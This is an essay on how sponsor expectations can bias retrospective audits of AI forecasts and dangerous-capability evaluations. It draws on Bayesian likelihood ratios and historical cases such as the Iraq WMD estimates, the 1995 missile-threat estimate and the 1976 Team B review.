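# Retrospective audits of AI forecasts and dangerous-capability evaluations when the sponsor expects a particular answer

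## What a retrospective audit is and when it can change the sponsor's mind

A retrospective audit of forecasts is a systematic check of past predictions against what happened later. Weather services and central banks routinely audit their own forecasts, governments do it after intelligence failures, and several people have now done it for predictions about artificial intelligence. Their results conflict. Patrick Grady's online catalogue, the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), lists forecasts of human-level AI, superintelligence and mass job loss that failed to come true on time, along with some whose date has yet to arrive. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and concluded that almost everybody except the heads of AI companies had expected too little. Even if both are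 right about every prediction they cover, a reader may still not know whether forecasters generally expect too much of AI or too little. It is hard to tell how much each result depends on the events and how much on what its author already believed.

Governments and companies plan around these forecasts, which change a lot. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a large expert survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. A survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. They also found that the field has too few resolved forecasts, meaning predictions with a known outcome, to judge how far to trust new ones. They recommend, among other things, comparing the predictions of influential models with outcomes as the evidence comes in.

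### The terms

A forecast is a statement about a future event or quantity that somebody can later check. Forecasts are easiest to check when they include a date and a probability. Many predictions about AI include neither, so the auditor has to decide what would have counted as the prediction coming true.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as help with a bioweapon or a cyberattack. It describes the model as it is today, but developers and governments use the result to decide whether to release the model, so they treat it as a prediction of what people will be able to do with the model after release. Later events can confirm or contradict that prediction, which is why the same kind of audit applies.

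The direction of error is whether predictions were on the whole too high (overestimates) or too low (underestimates). For dates this is reversed, because predicting too early a year overestimates progress, as somebody did who in 1965 expected human-level machines by 1985. Direction is different from accuracy, since individual forecasts can miss badly but show no overall direction if their errors cancel out.

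The sponsor is whoever orders or pays for the audit, and the prior is the sponsor's belief, before the audit, about what it will find. Muehlhauser (2016) did an early audit of this kind for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation then investigating the risks of advanced AI. He had encountered the view that AI was repeatedly over-hyped, and he wanted to know whether the record of past forecasts justified correcting present ones. A possible answer was therefore circulating before the audit began, which is normal because people seldom pay for an answer to a question on which they have no opinion.

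### A prior is not an interest

A sponsor has an interest if it gains something when the verdict comes out one way. For example, an investor trying to sell shares in an AI company gains if readers conclude that progress keeps beating expectations. A historian who has read many failed predictions and expects to find more has a prior, but may gain nothing from either verdict.

*Independence*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, lists a "self-interest threat", which comes from a financial or other interest, separately from a "bias threat", which comes from political, ideological, social or other convictions. Under these standards, convictions alone do not disqualify an auditor, but preconceptions about a programme become a threat when they are "strong enough to affect the auditor’s objectivity".

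The fullest defence of this distinction comes from medicine. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, begin with a Scottish lawsuit of 2005 in which a lifelong smoker sued Imperial Tobacco and lost. The company had paid its expert witnesses handsomely, the plaintiff's experts had worked for nothing, and the judge thought the unpaid ones more biased because they had given their careers to the subject. Bero and Grundy think he had it backwards, and they offer three rules of thumb for telling a conflict of interest from a mere belief or background:

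- A person can in principle get rid of a conflict of interest. A researcher can sell shares but cannot unlearn a training.
- A conflict of interest pushes in a predictable direction. Company funding tilts results towards the company, whereas scientists who want glory can find it on either side of a dispute.
- A conflict of interest can reach far beyond one person, because a sponsor's money spreads one viewpoint across a whole literature.

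As a practical warning, they cite an analysis of cases in which the US Food and Drug Administration excluded experts from its advisory committees for "intellectual conflicts of interest". According to the analysis, each exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and none of the excluded experts had supported the drug or device in question. The people who stayed also had beliefs, but nobody had counted those as a problem.

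Not everyone in medicine accepts such a sharp distinction. A newer paper, *Understanding “interests”*, counts personal beliefs among non-financial interests. It cites growing evidence that such interests can cause problems for researchers and physicians, but notes that there is less empirical work on them than on financial interests.

The rules of thumb also fit a sponsor less well than a lone scientist. A sponsor cannot shed a belief, so by the first rule the belief is not a conflict. But everyone involved may know which way the sponsor leans, and the sponsor's money can bias every stage of the work in that direction, so by the second and third rules it is one. A reasonable reading is that the prior is acceptable in itself, since somebody who is 80% sure of something may have excellent reasons, but becomes a problem when the person who holds it also controls how the auditor reaches a verdict.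 An audit therefore needs a test of its procedure that works whatever the sponsor believes.

### The test

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) illustrates the idea with a parable. One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and imperfect signs hint at which. A clever arguer sells his services to the box owner who bids more, writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, and then lists every sign that favours box B above it. A second person lists all the signs on both boxes before writing down a probability. Different signs would have changed the second person's probability but not the arguer's conclusion, so the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner bid more.

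For an audit the point becomes a ratio:

P(verdict "overestimated" | they were overestimates) / P(verdict "overestimated" | they were not)

The numerator is the chance that the auditor reports overestimates when the forecasts were in fact too high. The denominator is the chance of the same report when they were about right or too low. If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the verdict carries no information, however much work went into the audit. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more strongly the verdict supports the conclusion that the forecasts were too high.

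The rules in the archive's *Methodology & scope* admit a prediction whose date has passed only if events have falsified it or its author has retracted it. The closed entries would therefore all be failures, giving a ratio of 1, whether nine predictions in ten had failed or one in ten. Such a list can serve Grady's stated purpose of preserving forecasts and their outcomes, but it cannot measure the direction of error.

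The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, objects that Yudkowsky is too harsh on arguers who start from the conclusion. A convincing case for a false claim is often hard to build, so if an arguer manages one, that is some evidence for the claim. The two positions are compatible, because the arguer's conclusion was fixed in advance and has a likelihood ratio of 1, while the quality of the supporting case can vary with the facts. A sponsor who suspects that the auditor's verdict was decided in advance can still learn something from how good the supporting evidence is and how much the auditor had to leave out.

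### A worked example

Suppose a sponsor is 80% sure that AI forecasts ran too high, which is odds of 4 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the sponsor's new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

A first auditor reports "overestimated" 95% of the time when that is true and 85% of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 95/85, or about 1.12. A finding of "overestimated" from this auditor therefore raises the sponsor's odds from 4:1 to about 4.5:1, or from a probability of 80% to about 82%.

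A second auditor reports "overestimated" 85% of the time when it is true and 15% of the time when it is false. The ratio is 85/15, or about 5.7, and the same verdict now raises the sponsor's confidence to about 96%. If this auditor finds the opposite, the ratio is 15/85, the odds drop to about 0.7, and the sponsor's confidence falls to about 41%.

A high rate of correct verdicts doesn't show that an audit is informative. Under the sponsor's own assumptions, the first auditor is right about 79% of the time, but someone who wrote "overestimated" on every report without opening a file would be right 80% of the time.

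The example also shows when an audit can reverse the sponsor's view rather than only weaken it. To bring odds of 4 to 1 below even, a contrary verdict has to be more than four times as likely when the sponsor is wrong as when the sponsor is right. The first auditor's contrary verdicts are only three times as likely (15% against 5%), so they leave the sponsor at 57%, and no report from that auditor could reverse the sponsor's view. If an auditor is equally reliable in both directions, the auditor's accuracy must exceed the sponsor's confidence. A sponsor who is 95% sure would need an auditor who is right more than 95% of the time. The 85% auditor could still bring that sponsor down to about 77%, which would be enough to change some decisions.

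Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, follows a model that Calvert published in 1985 and argues that a slanted adviser can be worth having, because when an adviser who leans one way unexpectedly recommends the other, the leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not have conveyed. Whether this applies to audits depends on what causes the slant. Suppose pressure from the sponsor turns four out of five of the unwelcome verdicts from the second auditor above into welcome ones, regardless of the facts. This auditor now reports "overestimated" 97% of the time when it is true and 83% of the time when it is false.

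| Auditor | "Overestimated" when true / when false | Sponsor's belief after "overestimated" | Sponsor's belief after the opposite verdict | How often the sponsor should expect the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the sponsor | 95% / 85% | 82% | 57% | 7% |
| Follows the facts | 85% / 15% | 96% | 41% | 29% |
| Follows the facts, under pressure | 97% / 83% | 82% | 41% | 6% |

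Pressure has made agreement almost uninformative but left disagreement exactly as informative as it was. To that extent, Myers is right that an audit contradicting its sponsor deserves attention even when the set-up looked bad. But the sponsor now gets the unwelcome answer about 6% of the time instead of 29%, so it loses most of what it could have learned from the audit. The first row also shows that a contrary verdict from a biased auditor may be partly noise.

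### Why an honest auditor may lean

This can happen without anyone cheating. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the supervisor judges their performance subjectively. An auditor who hopes for another contract is in a similar position, because the sponsor usually has no independent measure of the audit's quality.

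An auditor has an incentive to agree with the sponsor, because disagreeing damages the auditor's reputation even when the sponsor reasons flawlessly. For example, the 80% sponsor might think the auditor is equally likely to be the reliable one from the second row or to be guessing. The sponsor expects a reliable auditor to report "overestimated" 71% of the time and a guesser to do so half the time. Hearing "overestimated" therefore raises the sponsor's confidence that the auditor is reliable from 50% to 59%, while hearing the opposite lowers it to 37%.

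The same doubt lets the sponsor attribute part of an unwelcome verdict to the auditor's incompetence. The sponsor's belief therefore falls from 80% to only 66%, whereas a trusted auditor's verdict would have lowered it to 41%. An audit can change the sponsor's mind only if its verdict depends on the facts and the sponsor has reason to believe that it does. A one-off audit has no track record that shows the two rates, so the sponsor and readers have to infer them from how the auditor did the work, asking at each step whether different facts could have produced a different report.

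### Where a belief can enter

Existing rules on independence cover this only in part. The standards of the GAO require auditors to be independent of the party whose work they examine, and state that where somebody else ordered the audit, the requirement does not extend to that party. Sarma and colleagues draw the line in a similar place: they want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and sustained capability evaluation to sit outside the leading AI laboratories. An auditor could meet both demands and still depend on a sponsor with firm views for next year's income. The GAO's separate category of "undue influence" reaches further, since it covers pressure from any source outside the audit organisation, and its examples include interference with the scope, the choice of items to examine, staff appointments, funds and the content of the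 report. For an audit of AI forecasts or evaluations, the points of entry are these:

- the order, where the sponsor decides when to look and what to ask
- the panel, where somebody chooses the people who will judge
- payment, including the prospect of more work
- the sample, meaning which predictions count and which drop out
- grading, where an auditor has to call a vague or half-fulfilled prediction right or wrong
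- the statistics, which turn a set of grades into a direction of error
- publication, where somebody decides whether, when and in what words the result appears

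## When a review is ordered and what it is asked

Sponsors seldom pay for a review of forecasts that seem to have worked. They order one after a surprise, when they already know in which direction the forecasters erred. In *The mother of all post-mortems*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2017), who had written a post-mortem for the CIA, points out that Britain held the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war because almost everyone agreed the war had failed, while successes "appear self-validating" and rarely get close scrutiny.

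Ordering reviews mostly after visible disasters can skew the advice that forecasters receive. Suppose an agency makes 100 forecasts of how dangerous various things will be. Sixty are about right, 20 are far too low and 20 are far too high, so its errors have no overall direction. Half of the underestimates lead to a review because they tend to end in visible disasters, but only one in 20 overestimates does, because usually nothing happens. Reviewers will therefore look at ten underestimates and one overestimate. Even if they are all honest and competent, they will tell the agency in ten of their 11 reports that it worried too little. If the agency takes the advice, its next forecasts will run too high.

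Dangerous-capability evaluations and AI forecasts differ in which errors attract attention. An attack may reveal that an evaluation missed an ability. A needless alarm may delay a release, and nobody can see what would have happened without the delay. But a forecast of superintelligence by a certain year is easy to mock if that year passes without it, so AI forecasts can trigger reviews whether they overestimate or underestimate progress.

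### From one error on Iraq to the opposite one

American intelligence agencies made both errors on Iraq within 12 years. The main account is the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). President Bush set up the commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to explain the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD).

According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, US intelligence agencies estimated in November 1990 that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because analysts had detected no coordinated programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered that Iraq had been pursuing several ways to enrich uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected.

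In the following years the analysts tried not to be caught out again. In October 1997 the agencies' joint committee on atomic energy judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce the material for a weapon. The committee had no firm evidence that work had restarted, but couldn't be sure whether that period had already begun. By October 2002 the agencies jointly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and had probably stockpiled 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found that the nuclear work had essentially ended in 1991 and that there were no substantial stockpiles.

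The WMD Commission concluded that the shock of 1991, together with Saddam Hussein's evasions and the attacks of September 11, "contributed decisively" to the 2002 estimate. According to its case study, analysts began with the sensible hypothesis that a government that had hidden weapons before was probably hiding them again. This hypothesis became a presumption, and analysts came to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons. Some then treated contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. For example, Iraq was buying aluminium tubes with the same dimensions and material as those in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. Iraq's answer could not help them judge what the tubes were for, because they would have reached the same conclusion whatever it said.

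People who have been proved wrong take care not to repeat the mistake and are then likely to make the opposite one. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, calls this overlearning. He treats it as one of several causes of the error about Iraq's weapons, along with poor sources and a failure to test the belief that Iraq was deceiving everyone. He also notes that all intelligence services seem to have believed Iraq had the weapons, even in countries that opposed the war. This counts against political pressure in Washington as the main explanation, but not against overlearning, which could have affected every service because none had seen the true size of Iraq's programme before 1991. Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, published in July 2004, also detected a tendency to over-react to earlier errors.

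The evidence for the link is still a single sequence of events that investigators reconstructed afterwards. Raising the estimates after 1991 was also reasonable, as the commission accepts. The analysts' mistake was to stop testing the new view. An auditor therefore can't assume that forecasters whose estimates were once too low are now estimating too high, but someone should check whether they are.

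The commission added case studies of Libya and Afghanistan so that it would not judge the agencies on Iraq alone, and found that they had assessed Libya's nuclear and chemical programmes correctly. It also wanted official contrarians to argue in both directions, and criticised Team B, a review panel of the 1970s, for only taking a harder line.

### What the order left out

In January 2004 the former chief weapons inspector David Kay told Congress that the pre-war assessments were "almost all wrong". Within days, Bush announced a commission (PBS, 2004). According to an account from the Association of Former Intelligence Officers (AFIO, 2014), he hoped to head off a congressional panel.

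A congressional panel might have had a broader mandate. *S. 1946*, a bill that US Senator Jon Corzine introduced in November 2003, proposed a commission on the "collection, analysis, reporting, use, and dissemination" of intelligence on Iraq. Bush's order, as FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) summarises it, instead directed the WMD Commission to examine whether the agencies had the authority, organisation, training and resources to warn of weapons of mass destruction. The commission states that it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments". It interviewed many policymakers, but only about how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgements. All 74 of its recommendations are about improving the intelligence agencies.

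Both parties could benefit from this limit. As Jervis explains, blaming intelligence made the administration look like an innocent victim and gave cover to Democrats who had supported the war. Republicans resisted letting official investigations examine how the administration had presented the evidence to the public. The Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* records that some critics doubted the conclusions' value for this reason. The Senate Intelligence Committee took up the omitted question in a second phase of its own inquiry. The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* argues that this phase showed the administration had solicited intelligence and then used it to "substantiate" its public claims.

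A review's answers can be right even when its order is narrow. The commission asked whether policymakers had pressed analysts to change their judgements, and the analysts all said no, though the commission thought the atmosphere had discouraged scepticism. Jervis at first suspected that analysts had been pressed, but came to think the official reports were largely correct on this point. The narrow order still mattered, because readers who wanted to know what had gone wrong over Iraq learned only about failures inside the agencies.

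Britain held a broader review and then a much broader one. The first, led by Butler, covered discrepancies between the intelligence the government gathered, evaluated and *used* before the Iraq war. The Liberal Democrats still refused to take part because the review wouldn't cover the political decision to fight. Butler concluded that the government's public dossier of September 2002 put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear.

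The Chilcot inquiry, which the government announced in 2009, covered the period from the summer of 2001 to July 2009, including the decision to go to war and the occupation. According to Jervis's summary, it found that the leaders consistently exaggerated the case to the public, dismissed the uncertainties that overconfident assessments still contained, and bypassed normal procedures. The inquiry took seven years, and Jervis thought it mostly confirmed what scholars already believed. He also wished it had examined why neither country's agencies revised their estimates in the last month before the war, when Iraq was cooperating and inspectors were finding nothing.

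Whoever orders an audit of AI forecasts faces the same choice. A laboratory may publish a test result with caveats, which a minister or journalist then leaves out. If the audit covers only the forecasters, any exaggeration by the people who quoted them will go unrecorded or look like the forecasters' own.

### Two reviews of one missile estimate

The wording of the question can matter even when two panels review nearly the same facts. In November 1995 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 95-19, on missile threats to North America. According to the GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), the estimate's main judgement was that no country other than the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten the contiguous 48 states or Canada within 15 years.

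The chairman of a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing recalled that some in the Clinton administration had used the estimate to justify deferring a missile defence system. Opponents alleged that politics had shaped the estimate. The Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* cited the 1991 underestimate of Iraq's nuclear programme as a reason to distrust it. Congress responded by ordering two reviews in its defence bill for 1997.

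For the first, the bill required the director of the CIA to convene independent experts to review the estimate's "underlying assumptions and conclusions", in the words of the Arms Control Association. Robert Gates, a former director, chaired the panel. Its report, which the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996) reproduces, found no politicisation and judged the case against an early intercontinental missile to be "even stronger than presented in the NIE". The panel criticised the estimate for neglecting cruise missiles, shorter-range missiles fired from ships, and threats to Alaska and Hawaii. It partly blamed the narrowing of the scope during drafting. The US Space Command had also asked about threats to troops and allies abroad, which the estimate never addressed. The panel wanted senior officials to ensure that a requester's wording doesn't predetermine the outcome.

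A commission led by Donald Rumsfeld carried out the second review. According to its *Executive Summary* (1998), its mandate was to "assess the nature and magnitude of the existing and emerging ballistic missile threat". The commission didn't have to say whether NIE 95-19 was right. It concluded unanimously that a country with a well-developed industry based on the Soviet Scud missile could fly a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to do so, and that the United States might not know of the decision for several of those years.

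Readers took the two reports as opposite verdicts, but much of the difference was in the question:

| | NIE 95-19, whose main conclusion the Gates panel supported | Rumsfeld Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 48 states and Canada | All 50 states |
| Missiles | Chiefly home-built, of intercontinental range | Also shorter-range missiles fired from ships or from other countries |
| When the clock starts | 1995 | When a country decides to build one |
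| What is claimed | It will not happen by 2010 | It could happen in about five years |

A third review, by Congress's auditors at the GAO, compared NIE 95-19 with two earlier estimates and asked whether all three were objective and supported by facts. It found that NIE 95-19 had stated its main judgement with complete certainty, which was unjustified given the estimate's own caveats and the gaps in intelligence. This finding is compatible with both of the other reports, since a forecast can be right and still be too certain.

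On August 31, 1998, six weeks after the Rumsfeld report, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong-1. It failed to put a satellite in orbit, but commentators took the launch as confirmation of the report. The third stage had surprised the intelligence agencies, and their surprise supported the commission's doubts about how much warning to expect. In *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official and a severe critic of Rumsfeld, checked the report again five years later. He found that no emerging missile power had tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental missile. North Korea's larger Taepo Dong-2 failed soon after launch in 2006, and the country did not test an intercontinental missile until July 2017. NIE 95-19 was therefore right about the period up to 2010.

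The Rumsfeld forecast is harder to grade because its five years start when a country decides to build the missile, and outsiders don't know that date. Thielmann called the forecast "spectacularly wrong", but he acknowledges that the commission could have been wrong about either the speed of development or the countries' intentions. If North Korea hadn't yet decided to build such a missile, the absence of a test is weak evidence of how fast it could have built one. Forecasts about what AI could do if a developer chose to build it are hard to grade for the same reason.

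The same bill established both reviews, according to the Arms Control Association, so Congress ordered the Rumsfeld Commission before it knew the Gates panel's result. This contradicts Thielmann's description of the commission as a new attempt by Republicans in Congress after the Gates panel had failed to change the agencies' view. But he makes a good case that the Rumsfeld report affected later estimates. In the next major estimate, in 1999, the agencies counted a missile as a threat from its first flight test rather than from when it was ready for use, and gave more prominence to what "could" happen than to what was likely. They expected a test of the Taepo Dong-2 that year, but the test came seven years later.

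### Reviews that don't wait for a failure

Economic forecasters have found ways to make reviews depend less on surprising results. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the British government's official forecasts, has a legal duty to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. Its *Forecast Evaluation Reports* therefore cover good years as well as bad ones, and errors in both directions. For example, economic growth was below its early forecasts for 2011 and 2012, and above its forecast for 2013. The reports also revealed that the OBR had repeatedly expected too much growth in productivity, meaning output per hour worked. The OBR acknowledged this in October 2017 and announced that it would lower its assumptions.

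The Independent Evaluation Office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) chooses its own topics. Its 2014 report, *IMF Forecasts: Process, Quality, and Country Perspectives*, examined how good the forecasts were without assuming a direction of error. The IMF's forecasts were about as accurate as private ones, but they predicted too much growth during recessions and crises. When the IMF lent to a country, its short-term forecasts for that country were mostly unbiased, but they tended to be optimistic in prominent cases where the loan was exceptionally large. Staff usually corrected these optimistic forecasts at the first review of the loan. An evaluator who had looked only at the prominent cases would have found a general bias towards optimism.

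A review that follows a failure can also be fair. British inflation passed 11% in October 2022, far above the Bank of England's forecasts. In July 2023 the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review how the Bank could forecast and communicate better in times of high uncertainty. Bernanke's report of April 2024 found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of other central banks and outside forecasters. This comparison made it hard to attribute the whole error to a bias peculiar to the Bank. He therefore recommended that the Bank modernise its software, improve its models and publish alternative scenarios, which would help whether the next forecast was too low or too high.

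### Rewriting a loaded question about AI

A sponsor who thinks that AI risk was oversold might ask an auditor, "Why were the warnings exaggerated?" The question assumes that they were, so an auditor who accepts it will look for causes such as publicity, funding or groupthink, all of which are easy to find in any large field, and will have no reason to look at forecasts that were too low. "Why did nobody see this coming?" similarly assumes that the forecasts were too low.

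A question that begins with "why" can be legitimate. The WMD Commission had to explain how the agencies had been so mistaken, but by then the Iraq Survey Group had established separately that they *were* mistaken. For AI forecasts as a whole nobody has settled the first question, so the order should start there:

*Take all forecasts about AI capabilities and harms that these organisations published between 2022 and 2024 and that came due by the end of 2026, including forecasts that something would not happen. How many were too high, too low or about right, and by how much? If the errors lean one way, what explains it?*

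The sponsor's belief is now one of the possible answers. The audit should include forecasts that something would not happen, because auditing only warnings can reveal false alarms but not false reassurance. If the sponsor also wants to know how officials or journalists used the forecasts, the order must include that question.

A schedule and a neutral question still leave several problems. A review can find a bias without correcting it. In November 2025, eight years after the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had admitted being too optimistic about productivity, it had to cut its productivity forecast again. The OBR also evaluates its own forecasts, and a schedule can't prevent a government from ordering a special review after the next surprise.

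Regular reviews are also poor at judging forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 3%. The probability of ten years without one is about 90% if the first is right and 74% if the second is. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so ten annual reviews without a catastrophe would hardly show which forecaster was closer. Panel members then have to rely on their own judgement, so the answer will depend heavily on who they are.

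## How the panel is chosen: the Team B review of 1976

In 1976 three panels of outside experts checked the estimates of Soviet nuclear forces that American intelligence agencies were giving the president. Historians call the panels Team B, though they often mean only the most controversial of the three. The sponsor was the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of scientists, business leaders and former officials who reported directly to the president. The board already believed the estimates were too low, and its members helped choose the panelists.

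### How the board got its review

The complaint was an old one. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE*, a history of how the agencies produced their estimates, found that the board was increasingly dissatisfied by 1968. The U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis* records that the board's chairman handed President Ford a letter on August 8, 1975, proposing a "competitive analysis". Outsiders would study the same secret data as the government's analysts and write a rival estimate.

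William Colby, the director of the CIA, deflected the proposal. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), he suggested that the board first examine the estimate then in preparation and decide afterwards what to do. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and asked again in April 1976. By then George Bush had succeeded Colby, and Ford was facing a challenge from hardliners in his own party. Pulcini says Ford gave in because of that challenge.

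Some CIA officials thought the board wanted a gloomier estimate rather than a more accurate one. In the memo *PFIAB Study* (May 1976), the CIA official George Carver quoted a paper by the board's own committee. The committee called the correctness of a technical judgement "less significant" than whether the estimate showed busy decision makers the range of possible threats. Carver, who was defending the CIA, concluded that the board wanted a list of everything the Soviets might do, without probabilities.

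Carver nevertheless helped to draft the ground rules, which the board's new chairman, Leo Cherne, sent to Bush in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (Cherne)*. They were mostly sensible:

- The outsiders would see all the data that the government's analysts (the "A Team") had, and would work independently of them.
- Both sides would finish their drafts at the same time, exchange them and defend them in person, without looking for a compromise.
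- Each side could then revise its draft and comment in writing on the other's.
- Recipients of the official estimate would get the outsiders' reports and both sets of comments with it.

The rule on membership was weaker because it did not require a range of views. Panel members needed expert knowledge and security clearance, and could not be working on the official estimate. The CIA director would choose them in consultation with the committee that had criticised the estimates.

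### Three panels under one set of rules

One panel examined the accuracy of Soviet long-range missiles, another examined Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third examined Soviet strategic objectives. The Senate committee judged that the two technical panels had contributed constructively, with real give-and-take between the two sides. The panel on Soviet objectives had little give-and-take with the other side on the broader issues. The board and the CIA director had agreed that it would write alternatives to the 1976 estimate, but it spent much of its effort criticising much earlier estimates.

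Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third panel. He worked with, among others, Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Paul Nitze, a veteran official. Pulcini describes several participants as well-known critics of détente (the policy of easing tension with Moscow) and of the arms-control talks.

The minutes of the panel's meetings, in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), show how the membership shaped the work. On August 18 Pipes remarked that the board had given the panel no fixed mandate, and that this was perhaps just as well. Before hearing their expert briefings, the participants agreed that their product would be a "lawyer's brief" and that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. The possible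 critics they considered for their draft were two members of the board's own committee and Albert Wohlstetter, who had argued in 1974 that the United States systematically underestimated Soviet forces.

The panel's report, reprinted in part by the National Institute for Public Policy, describes the task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the estimates implied. Cherne's rules had called for alternative judgements in any direction, but the panel narrowed the task to this one.

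The panel members disagreed on some points. At the meeting of September 8, Graham said that the Soviets were building forces to fight a war, and General John Vogt replied that they would rather avoid one. But nobody at the meeting had the job of arguing that the official estimate was right, or too high. *Team B Intelligence Coups* (Mitchell, 2006) gives an example of what could result. The panel found no evidence that the Soviets had a non-acoustic way to detect submarines, but suggested that they might have deployed one.

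All three panels had the same sponsor, rules and access to data, but the difference between them can't be attributed to membership alone, because the third panel also had the hardest question. Bush wrote in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)* that there was very little hard evidence on Soviet objectives. The technical panels weren't neutral either. At a joint meeting in September, the head of the accuracy panel said his group believed Soviet guidance instruments were better than the official estimate allowed, although it had no data on the guidance systems of two of the newest missiles. The comparison therefore fits a more limited conclusion, that a panel's leanings matter most where the evidence is too thin to contradict them.

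The agencies made things worse by sending relatively junior specialists to debate famous opponents. Sidney Graybeal, a CIA official who watched, compared the debate to a high-school team playing professional footballers.

### "Predetermined"

The Senate committee published its findings in February 1978. It accepted that outsiders should review the estimates and that Team B had made some valid criticisms. But it found that, because of who sat on the panel on Soviet objectives, "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". It also criticised the agencies' debating tactics, the loose monitoring of the panel, leaks to the press, and the official estimate, whose discussion of Soviet objectives was too brief to be useful.

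The committee deliberately didn't say which side was right about the Soviet Union. It recommended that outside reviews continue, with panels "broadly representative in character" and closer monitoring by whoever ordered the reviews. It also recommended that policymakers define the questions but not the answers, and that estimates openly state disagreements and their assumptions and point out findings that showed earlier estimates were wrong.

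Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart, a Democrat, criticized the exercise more harshly than the committee had, calling it "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the official process already let agencies dissent and that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than either the CIA or the State Department. He thought outsiders with known opinions had stifled balanced estimates instead of encouraging dissent.

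Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, defended the panel's one-sidedness, which he found "hardly surprising". The panel was meant to find out why earlier estimates had misled, he argued, so it made sense to pick people who disagreed with them. He suggested that a similar review in 1962 would have needed people who had doubted the "missile gap", an imaginary Soviet lead in missiles. He added that people will call any panel biased if they dislike its findings, and that the objective test is how well an arrangement or an argument has predicted recent events.

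Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, rejected the committee's whole approach. He argued that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody can judge two estimates while refusing to ask which one is true.

Wallop is right about what an estimate is for, but in 1978 the committee had no access to Soviet test results, while it could check how the board had picked the panel. Moynihan's defence works for a panel whose job is to attack an estimate, as long as readers treat the result as one side's case. It works less well if the sponsor presents the result as an independent assessment, and Team B described its report as an objective and non-partisan evaluation.

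### What the Soviet archives showed

Thirty years later, Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared the American estimates with Soviet documents, chiefly the papers of a Communist Party adviser on the defence industry. The most precise comparison is of missile accuracy, measured by the radius within which half the warheads land. A smaller radius makes a missile more dangerous, because only an accurate warhead can destroy a missile in a hardened silo.

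| Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads | US estimate before Team B | US estimate after Team B | Soviet data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, from 1974 | 470 m | about 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, from 1979 | 280 m | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

The agencies had overrated Soviet missile accuracy before Team B, and after its challenge they overrated the first generation even more. The challenge came from one of the two panels that the Senate committee had praised. Its discussions with the agencies were courteous and well informed, but they made the estimate less accurate. The change was small, and Podvig thinks it mattered only in combination with later errors, including the agencies' reading of new missile tests in 1977. By his calculation, US intelligence credited the Soviet force in 1981 with an ability to destroy American silos that it had barely reached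 by 1991.

Podvig found nothing in the documents to suggest that a first strike on the United States was a Soviet goal. The Soviets had spent heavily on making their missiles survive an attack and had dropped a guided warhead that would have made them much more accurate. This evidence of their goals is indirect, but former Soviet officials gave similar testimony. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, nearly all of them said they had thought the Americans were preparing to strike first. Their answers give some support to Team B's complaint that US analysts assumed the Soviets saw nuclear weapons as Americans did, but not to its conclusion that Soviet leaders were above all offensively minded.

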